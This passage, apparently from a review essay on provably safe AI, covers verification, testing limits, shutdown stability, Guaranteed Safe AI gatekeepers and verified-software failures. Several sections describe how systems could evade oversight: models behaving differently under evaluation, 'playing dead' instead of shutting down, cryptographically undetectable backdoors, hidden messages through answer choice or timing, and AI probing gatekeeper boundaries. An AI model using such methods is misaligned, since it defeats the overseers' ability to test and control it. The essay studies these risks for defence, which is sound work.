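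The purchasing agent is much harder to describe this way if it is a language model. A customer can ask it to hand over the supplier records in countless ways, perhaps over several messages. Whether the agent's reply increases its control depends on what the customer and the suppliers do next. The imperfect formulas for power discussed earlier do not define a region of the network's output either, because they concern a whole environment and many future steps.

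safeNLP is the set of problems in the competition that comes closest to testing a safety property of language. Some of the problems use questions that ask whether a chatbot is human. Researchers paraphrase a question, and a separate program turns each version into a list of numbers, which represents a point. The researchers then find the smallest box that contains all the points, and the verifier tries to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

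Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside it. The proof also does not cover the program that produced the numbers. A box for requests to shut down would have the same faults, and nobody knows how to draw one for every situation in which an agent could gain power.

### What behaviour alone can establish

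Without such a description, developers have to rely largely on tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026) shows in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that tests, like training scores, cannot distinguish two policies that differ only in situations they never cover. Any given test record is as likely under one policy as under the other, so no analysis of the records can reveal which policy the system has.

The theorem follows almost immediately from the assumption that two such policies exist. It does not show that training is likely to produce the harmful one, and Santos-Grueiro does not present it as a universal impossibility result. The theorem applies whether or not the system can recognise a test, although the paper focuses on systems that can.

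A second result is more useful to testers. Let I be the amount of information that a system's observations give it about whether it is in a test or in real use, when the two are equally likely beforehand. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and real use by at most

√(2I).

If I is 0.005 bits, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If the system can always recognise a test, I is 1 bit and the formula sets no limit. Testers can therefore learn more by making their tests resemble real use.

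Even a small difference between testing and real use can matter when a system is widely used. Suppose one real conversation in a million contains a phrase that makes the system misbehave, and the tests never include it. The system's average behaviour is almost the same in testing and real use, but over a billion real conversations it misbehaves about 1,000 times.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always mark the bridge. One policy always steers away from the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails appeared only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

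In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced real use. The model did this perfectly on new requests. But when the instructions were worded differently, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. Santos-Grueiro treats this as further evidence that tests reveal little about a model's underlying policy. The result also suggests that varied wording can expose such a crude switch, though it might not expose a more robust one.

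### When acceptance of shutdown carries over

To predict how an agent will behave in a new setting, developers need an assumption that connects the new setting to the old one. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, assume that the two settings are similar. They use the same kind of model as Turner and colleagues, with a set of safe states, such as "off", that the agent cannot leave.

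Suppose that in the original setting, every policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average. The theorem requires that no unsafe state in the new setting closely resembles a safe one.

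To measure similarity, they define the distance between two states s and s′ as

d(s, s′) = max { c_R |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c_T W(s, s′, a) }

where the maximum is over all actions a. The first term compares the immediate rewards R. In the second, W compares where the action leads. It is the smallest average distance, again measured by d, over which one would have to move probability to turn one set of possible next states into the other. The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. Two settings are similar if every state in each has a close match in the other.

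The condition about unsafe states excludes what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". Suppose a software update replaces the server agent's "off" state with a sleep mode. At each step the agent can try to wake, which earns it a reward of 0.001 and succeeds with a probability of 1/1,000. If c_T is 0.9 and the state it wakes into is at a distance of 1 from "off", then sleep is only about 0.01 from "off". Someone who watched the sleeping agent for 100 steps would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing happen. But the agent wakes after 1,000 steps on average, and it never shuts down for good.

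Gunter and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small change of this kind can prevent every nearly optimal policy from reaching the real "off" state. They call the behaviour deceptive and compare it to how digital organisms behaved in evolution experiments. In their formal example, though, every action that used to lead to "off" now leads to the imitation, so the agent has no real shutdown to avoid. The example therefore shows a weakness in the similarity measure more than a tendency of agents to deceive.

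The guarantee also allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, or do harm, before it eventually shuts down. A designer could even satisfy the definition by giving every action a one-in-a-million chance of causing shutdown, in which case the agent would take about a million actions on average before shutting down.

The theorem may be hard to apply as well. The settings may have to be extremely similar, and the time needed to measure the distance between them grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the states makes the calculation take more than thirty times as long. The developer also has to know the reward function that the agent pursues, which is usually unknown for a learned system.

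A separate result for language models does not need a reward function. Gunter and colleagues represent each text the model receives as a point in the space of the model's internal numbers, and treat each word or part of a word it produces as an action. The model's output can change only at a limited rate as this point moves. They use this to calculate an upper limit on how much the probability of failing to shut down can rise when the inputs shift slightly. The result allows for a small chance of failure, which testers can estimate by running the model many times. But the permitted shift may again be too small to be useful, and replacing one word in an instruction can change its meaning completely.

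### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Developers can also examine the network itself through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's parameters what algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such explanations to shorten proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of inputs.

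There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. With longer lists, checking every input would soon become impossible.

The networks give each number in the list a weight and then copy the number with the greatest weight. The weight is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, so 63 gets about 41 times as much weight as 60. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A shorter proof can therefore focus on lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), assume the worst possible order, and extend the result to all lists.

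| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Uses lists with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Uses more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The proof in the second row needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But some of the other short proofs guarantee less than 0.001% accuracy, which is useless.

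The guarantees weaken because a proof has to cover the worst case for every part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 parts each add an unexplained error of up to 0.01. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. But the proof must cover the case where they all have the same sign and add up to 1. Gross and colleagues see this build-up of errors with no known structure as a key challenge for the method. It is likely to be worse in a large language model, which has many more parts that nobody can explain.

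These proofs also concern average accuracy. Even the exact proof in the first row leaves about 13,000 inputs on which a typical network is wrong. That may be acceptable for a network that compares numbers, but a single failure to accept shutdown could be serious. The method works for any formally defined score, so a developer could replace accuracy with a score for safe behaviour, but this would require the definition of power-seeking that is still missing.

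*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It recommends compact proofs for judging explanations produced by other methods, since a good explanation should give a short proof with a strong guarantee. For now, this may be a more realistic use of the method than certifying a large model.

### Replacing the network with a program

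Researchers who fully understand what a network does may no longer need the network. The two-neuron example computes x₂ + min(x₁, x₂) for all its allowed inputs. This is clearly never negative, and a programmer could use the formula instead.

Tegmark's research group has automated the translation of some small trained networks into programs. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and keep an internal state. Their method converts the state into whole numbers or bits, records how each new item changes it, and searches for a simple formula that matches the record. It then writes the result as a Python program. The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 did not solve.

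This is a small version of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to use neural networks to discover algorithms and verified code to run them. The proof only has to cover the extracted program. If the program differs from the network in some cases, it may perform worse, but a proof about the program still holds.

The tasks in the experiment, such as adding binary numbers, have short, exact solutions. Nobody knows a short program that can judge whether a supplier's email is honest, and there may not be one. When a task does have a short solution, developers can now often ask a language model to write the program directly. Vibecheck is a much larger program than any in Michaud and colleagues' experiment, and its creators did not have to extract it from a network.

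### Backdoors that nobody can find

Examining a network may not reveal a problem that someone has deliberately hidden. A backdoor is a behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, such as ignoring a shutdown signal whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, if certain problems in cryptography are hard to solve.

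Their first construction uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, although anyone can check it. The trainer adds a component that checks the input for a valid signature. If there is one, the network does what the trainer wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the two networks differ. Someone who looked inside the network might still notice the signature-checking component.

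Their second construction hides the backdoor even from people who can see all the network's parameters and training data. It applies to a simple type of network that starts with randomly chosen parameters. The trainer secretly picks these from a special distribution that looks random. No efficient method can then distinguish the network from one trained honestly.

A sound verifier would never certify that a network with a backdoor has no trigger, because that would be false. But an efficient sound verifier could not certify many honest networks of this type either, because its verdicts would then distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. The construction therefore limits how many safe networks such a verifier can approve, without making its approvals less trustworthy.

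These backdoors require a dishonest trainer, so they are not evidence that ordinary training hides power-seeking. They matter when a company buys a network from someone it does not trust, or when one AI system trains another. A customer could block the second construction by supplying the random numbers and checking that the trainer used them.

The first construction also assumes that digital signatures are secure, and the second assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points, are hard. Both assume only that no polynomial-time method can break the signatures or solve the lattice problems, so refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not by itself break either construction. A proof that P equals NP would make digital signatures insecure and break the first construction, but it would also mean that every ReLU network could be verified in polynomial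 time.

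## Does a proof about a model of the world hold in the world?

Guaranteed Safe AI leaves the trained network as it is and puts a gatekeeper around it, so nobody has to understand the network or find its backdoors. But the gatekeeper relies on proofs about a mathematical model of the world, and those proofs protect people only if the model allows for what really happens.

### From a proposal to an action

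Suppose an AI system controls the cooling in a hall full of servers, and the temperature must never go above 35°C. In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, the guarantee that it stays within this limit depends on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A gatekeeper then acts on the verifier's result.

In the *world model*, the servers heat the hall by h degrees a minute and the cooling removes u degrees, so the temperature T changes as follows:

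T(next) = T + h − u, with h between 1 and 3

The AI system chooses u, which can be anything from 0 to 4. The model gives no probabilities for h, so a proof has to cover every value from 1 to 3.

The *safety specification* is that T ≤ 35 at all times.

The *verifier* checks each proposed value of u. It could try to look hours ahead, but there is an easier way if the hall also has a simple backup controller that always cools at full power. Suppose the backup takes a minute to start, with no cooling in the meantime. A hall at 32 degrees or less reaches at most 32 + 3 = 35 before the backup starts, and then cools by at least 4 − 3 = 1 degree a minute. The verifier therefore only has to show that the AI system's choice leaves the hall at 32 degrees or less in the worst case:

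T + 3 − u ≤ 32

The *gatekeeper* carries out the proposal if it passes and otherwise switches to the backup. At 31 degrees, u = 2 passes because 31 + 3 − 2 = 32. But u = 1 could leave the hall at 33, so the gatekeeper rejects it. The hall may then reach 34 before the backup starts to cool it.

If the hall starts at 32 degrees or less, then by induction it never goes above 35, however badly the AI system chooses. Nora Ammann, who defends the framework in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls this design a black-box simplex architecture. The verifier checks only the next two minutes, one with the AI system in charge and one while the backup starts. It needs no information about how the AI system chose u.

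### Levels of assurance

Few real systems are this simple, so Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | None (0), or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Learned models of cause and effect that people can test (2) or that experts fully audit (3) | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physics (4), or no model, because the specification covers every possible world (5) |
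| Specification (levels 0–7) | None (0), human judges' intuitions (1), or ordinary language that an AI system interprets (2) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3), or logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts (4) | Rules that AI writes and people audit (5), comprehensive hand-written rules (6), or everything people might want (7) |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | None (0), or increasingly thorough tests (1–5) | Searches that would cover every case if they ran for ever (6–7) | A search with a known error after a limited time (8), a sound bound on the probability of failure (9), or a bound with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

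Only verifiers at level 8 or above give strong guarantees, and even these cannot make up for a weak world model. For example, a level 10 verifier paired with a level 1 world model would produce a short, readable proof about a simulator that nobody understands.

A proof at level 5 for world models covers every possible world, so it cannot depend on a mistaken model. This works for properties of a program alone, such as never sending a request while its own count is ten. But a proof about dominance has to cover effects on people, so it needs a model of how those effects come about. Dalrymple and colleagues require this model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. They allow a system to use rigorous models for its sensors and weaker ones for social phenomena, which they do not expect anyone to model as rigorously.

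### How a small hourly risk adds up

Often the best available result is a limit on the probability of failure. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of leaving the safe region in any one hour is at most 0.001, whatever happened before. The chance of staying inside for n hours is then at least 0.999^n, so the chance of leaving at some point is at most

1 − 0.999^n.

| Time in operation | Proven limit on the chance of leaving the safe region |
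|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% |
| 1 day | 2.4% |
| 1 week | 15% |
| 30 days | 51% |
| 1 year | 99.98% |

The system may be much safer than the proof guarantees, but the proof provides almost no evidence that it will stay safe for a year. To guarantee a risk of at most 1% over a year, the verifier would need to prove that the risk in each hour is at most about 1.1 in a million.

The same arithmetic applies to mistakes in the world model. Suppose a policy always meets its specification in the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the policy then meets the specification in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the servers have a 1-in-1,000 chance each hour of producing more heat than the model allows, the table also applies to the cooling proof, even though that proof contains no probabilities.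 Engineers have to estimate ε from experience, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the proof was supposed to remove.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. The risk still adds up, because 365 daily approvals that each allow a risk of up to 2.4% allow up to 99.98% over the year. Renewing approval helps if each new proof can use the latest measurements to establish a lower limit.

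The critic Andrew Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. Ammann replies that short periods may be enough, and the cooling hall supports this. The hall's verifier checks only the next two minutes, but repeating the check keeps the hall safe as long as the model remains accurate.

The design depends on a backup that can always return the system to safety. This is a serious problem when the risk is dominance, because an agent that gains control over people may take away their means of regaining it. After the purchasing agent's lock-in, for example, the customer can still switch the agent off, but no simple backup controller can read the supplier records. A verifier would have to recognise the last moment at which the customer could still recover, which requires a model of dependence.

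### Models that are wrong or incomplete

Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about symbols, which are only a simplified picture of physical things. A proof about the server hall might not account for somebody installing hotter processors or leaving a door open on a summer day. He also argues that a prover would need detailed and complete data about the starting state of the world.

Ammann's answer is again a sound over-approximation. If the thermometer may be wrong by up to one degree, the verifier can add one degree to every reading. A reading of 31 then counts as 32, so the AI system has to choose u = 3 instead of u = 2. The hall uses more energy than necessary, but the proof still holds.

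She also recommends a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to the backup if they differ. Such monitors are common in engineering, but they don't always work. Suppose new processors heat the hall by 5 degrees a minute. Starting at 32 degrees with u = 3, the hall reaches 34 before the monitor detects the mismatch and 39 by the time the backup has started. Even at full power, the backup removes only 4 degrees a minute, so the hall keeps getting hotter.

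The backup failed because its proof relied on the same mistaken limit as the rest of the system. A backup that cut power to the servers would stop the heating without relying on that limit, although it might still act too late to keep the hall below 35 degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly recommend that a self-driving car's backup rely on weaker assumptions about its surroundings than the main system does. The car cannot simply turn off in traffic, so the backup must also be able to bring it to a safe stop.

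A critic who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the framework praised monitoring in a comment on Ammann's reply, but called it pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring checks the model. The critic's stronger complaint is that some advocates cite closed, well-understood settings to argue that the framework is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important.

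Ammann accepts much of this limit on scope. She thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. It is also meant for AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles just by computing. A system that could do so might find an effect that the model of physics leaves out.

### Biology as a test case

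The two sides disagree most concretely about machines that make DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann instead proposes a cautious test. A computer would check whether any protein the virus codes for could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus into a cell. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

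This would be far easier than simulating a body, but it is a sound over-approximation only if the list of human surface proteins is complete and the computer's predictions never miss a dangerous interaction. It also covers only one kind of harm, since a sequence that codes for a toxin could be dangerous without helping a virus enter a cell. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that biologists know enough for a proof of this kind, because he estimates that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

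Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal for verified DNA machines, says he meant for a biosafety board to draw up a list of permitted sequences. The machine would have to prove only that it makes nothing else, not work out which sequences are safe. The proof would then concern a comparison between two strings of letters rather than biology. The board could still make a mistake, and scientists would have to wait for it to approve anything new.

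### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model shifts the problem without solving it, so he would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Replacing one problem with another can be useful if the new problem is easier. In the server hall, the original question is whether an opaque network will ever let the temperature rise too far. The new question is whether the servers can ever heat the hall by more than 3 degrees a minute, which engineers can answer from the servers' maximum power. For the purchasing agent, the original question is whether the network will ever manipulate the customer. The new question might be which messages could manipulate the customer, but nobody knows how to answer that either.

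Dalrymple and colleagues offer a reason for optimism. The most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would be possible only if the world were predictable enough to model. But a system seeking control needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the system might propose. The system's knowledge may also be spread over billions of parameters, in a form people cannot audit.

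Proponents of formal verification make a better argument when they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model lets outsiders see and challenge those assumptions. A company that relies on tests also assumes that the servers will not get much hotter, but may never have written this down.

AI might also help to write the models. Dickson thinks it will help much more with proofs than with modelling and specification. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of models and to find surprising cases that the drafts get wrong. She wants people to audit the results, because a system trying to gain power could otherwise leave a gap in the model its gatekeeper uses.

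### Modelling people who can be persuaded

Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of it, because they do not expect anyone to write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. This can work well in traffic, where a proof might allow for a pedestrian who stops, walks or runs at up to a certain speed.

Worst-case verification works less well for persuasion. Suppose the customer can answer the purchasing agent's message by approving an order, refusing it or giving the agent control of the company's bank account. If the model includes the third response, a worst-case verifier has to reject every message, including "Your delivery has arrived". If the model leaves it out, the proof assumes that no message can persuade the customer to hand over the account, which is what was in doubt.

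One solution is to assume the worst about the customer and limit what the customer can do. Suppose the bank lets any one person spend at most £10,000 a day and requires two people to approve any change to that limit. A proof can then treat the customer as completely under the agent's influence and still show that the agent controls no more than £10,000 a day. This is a sound over-approximation of one person's psychology that doesn't require blocking every message. But the limit holds only if the agent cannot influence the second person, either directly or through the customer.

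Another solution is to limit how much the AI system can communicate. If an AI system drawing up a delivery schedule finds 1,024 equally good ones, its choice among them could carry a hidden message of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is both correct and unique. For example, the developer could ask for the cheapest schedule and add a rule for breaking ties. The AI system can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit.

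In the comments on Ammann's reply, one reader asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than N bits, but pointed out several difficulties:

- Nobody knows a safe value for N, and it may be lower for messages that arrive within a minute than for messages spread over a year.
- An AI system could send information through the time it takes to answer. If an observer can distinguish 1,024 different delays, the delay carries another 10 bits. A gatekeeper could prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.
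- Several AI systems might coordinate. If 1,000 copies each sent one bit a day, they could together send 365,000 bits a year, enough for about 45,000 characters of plain text.

Even a unique answer with no hidden message can change who has control. A company that follows the AI system's schedule every day for years may lose the staff who knew how to make one. Each answer would pass the verifier, because the dependence comes from people's decision to rely on the system.

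Large groups are sometimes easier to model than individuals. If each of 10,000 households independently has a 10% chance of running a kettle at a given moment, about 1,000 kettles will be on, and the number will almost never exceed 1,200. An electrical grid operator can therefore rely on a limit without understanding any one household. But the calculation assumes that households act independently. If an AI system can send all of them the same convincing message, they may all switch on their kettles at once, so the limit can fail when somebody is trying to influence people.

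### What happened to verified software

Programmers have used formal proofs on real software long enough to see where verified systems fail. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that its 8,700 lines of C behave as an abstract specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the project took about 20 person-years. Early testing and use had found 16 defects in the code, and the verification found another 144.

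The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly all worked correctly. Researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. The hardware assumption is harder to remove. In 2018, researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that can leak secrets through the way processors run instructions ahead of time. Coopersmith (2026) points out on a security mailing list that formal proofs gave no defence because processors "did things differently than our models of them assumed". Dalrymple and colleagues add that attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

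In its HACMS programme, DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether verified software could withstand attack. One target was the Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter running seL4 and other verified software. According to Hartnett's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016), a team of professional hackers could easily have taken over the helicopter at the start of the project. After engineers rebuilt its software, the hackers had six weeks and access to one part of its computer system, but they could not break into the rest. This is good evidence that verified software can contain an attacker who already controls one component, which is what a gatekeeper has to do. But the hackers were attacking only the software, and a helicopter with perfect software will still follow orders from a deceived operator.

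Compilers show the difference between verified and unverified code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random programs to find cases where compilers translate them wrongly. It found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler tested had some. In CompCert, a compiler with a computer-checked proof of correctness, the errors came from parts that the proof did not cover. For example, CompCert's model of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so the compiler produced instructions that the processor could not use. After the developers fixed the known errors, Csmith found no more wrong translations in about six years of processor time.

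Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reports 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified program to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols.

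AI can now write verified programs, and their bugs follow the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. An AI agent ran the program about 105.8 million times on inputs designed to break it and found no memory errors in its own code.

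A malicious file of only 156 bytes could crash lean-zip. The part of the program that reads archives relied on a false size given in the file, and nobody had proved anything about that part. The same kind of file also triggered a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on.

Hidden faults at these boundaries matter more if the system behind the gatekeeper looks for them. Csmith generated its programs at random, but an AI system trying to get past a gatekeeper could concentrate on the code that connects it to the network.

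### When the proof checker is wrong

The checker is one of the parts that people have to trust. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, accepted Kumar's disproof even though it was wrong.

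The fault was in Lean's kernel, the program that checks whether each proof is valid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel failed to check part of certain complicated definitions. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could use this gap to prove any statement. For a gatekeeper, that would include the statement that a dangerous action is safe. De Moura reports that the developers published a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

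A second, independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. It did not have the same bug, but the version in use had a different one, and the disproof exploited both. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. Independent checkers therefore help, but two checkers can fail together if somebody searches for a flaw in each.

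Lean's developers have since added checkers that are themselves verified. Anthropic's Claude wrote the first, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under Joachim Breitner's supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura explains that the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. The compiler and runtime used to build con-leche could also contain errors, so the developers made a second version in another programming language, which is unlikely to be affected by the same error.

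Mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. That is reassuring, although AI agents have cheated on many other automatic checks.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Better proof checkers cannot correct a specification that differs from what people meant. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with a deliberately faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes. Six checkers correctly accepted a proof of the faulty statement.

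The trick relied on how Lean subtracts counting numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). It gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative, so 6 − 20 = 0. If someone carelessly writes "p + q equals n" as "p + q − n = 0", the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the formula for every even n from 6 upwards, including 20. Karazoupis checked 999,998 even numbers and found that this pair gave the wrong sum for all but one of them.

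A gatekeeper that accepted this theorem in place of the real conjecture would approve Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program, which performs a forbidden action if it ever finds a counterexample. The program might still be safe, but the gatekeeper would have no valid proof that it is.

Mistakes like this can also happen by accident when AI translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give several examples in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They argue that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not match the proof written for human readers. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, and that this problem is harder than the halting problem. That result does not prevent people from checking a particular translation, just as the halting problem does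 not prevent them from proving that a particular program halts.

For AI safety, it matters little whether a formal proof matches a written one, because an AI system may prove a safety property by any method. But people must check that the formal statement of the property matches what they want. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) likewise advises readers to run some tests before trusting AI-generated Lean code, even when the checker accepts it.

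A useful test is to try the statement on cases with known answers. Anyone who tried n = 20 in Karazoupis's formula would find that 3 + 3 satisfies it. The owner of the server agent could list unacceptable outcomes, such as an employee renting fifty machines on the agent's behalf, and check whether the specification forbids each one. The limit of ten servers would fail this test, but only if the owner thought to include the employee case.

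## Can provably safe designs compete with learned ones?

Most of the guarantees described so far make the system less efficient or less capable. The cooling system uses more energy than it needs, and the purchasing agent that can send only seven messages can't negotiate or look for a new supplier. A developer who accepts these drawbacks has to compete with others who don't, so a provably safe design could work well and still find no users.

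### Why developers favour learning

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The chess computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, dismaying researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. General methods also prevailed in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton says built-in knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off and methods that can use more computation do better. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but this does not improve hand-written rules.

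Today's leading general-purpose models are all learned systems. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* describes them as transformers that first learn to predict the next piece of text from much of the public internet. Their prediction error falls as a power law in computation, data and parameters. For example, if the exponent for computation is 0.05, ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). A company can therefore estimate how much a bigger budget will reduce the error, but it has no such rule for a program that its staff write by hand.

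Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of having AI write verified software, and would use such software wherever it works better. But he doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning at what it does best. People will still choose learned systems for those tasks, and someone has to deal with their risks.

Sutton's examples all compare how well systems perform a task, so they are stronger evidence against some provable designs than others. A purchasing agent made entirely of hand-written rules would probably be worse than a language model at judging whether a supplier's email is honest. A gatekeeper does not have to make that judgment. Similarly, a Go program can learn all of its strategy while a few hand-written lines stop it from playing illegal moves. Finding a proof is also a kind of search, which Sutton names as one of the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

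Sutton's argument is a bigger problem for world models. He thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe space, objects or other agents, because the complexity of the world is endless. If he is right, a hand-written model of how people respond to persuasion will always leave something out, and a learned one will be hard to audit.

### A race between developers

Competition can also lead developers to skip precautions that they know how to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI system. They make these assumptions:

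- Each team's ability c is a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

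Suppose that no team knows any team's ability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth s(1 − e), so the extra chance of winning is worth (x/µ) × es. But the team would have won some races anyway, and its chance of disaster in those is now higher, which costs it x/n. The gain and the loss balance when

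s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

For example, when µ = 1, giving up all precautions helps as much as the largest possible lead in ability. If two teams then compete and each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster (e = 1), they choose s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of ability (µ) | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
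|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. In the two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own ability, whether or not it also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind.

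The model assumes that a single race decides everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that no customer or government can punish carelessness, so its percentages are not forecasts. Real customers may prefer a reliable system, which would fit Gray Swan's finding that two of the most capable models are among those that cheat least. Much depends on what the competition rewards, as in Hendrycks's argument about selection.

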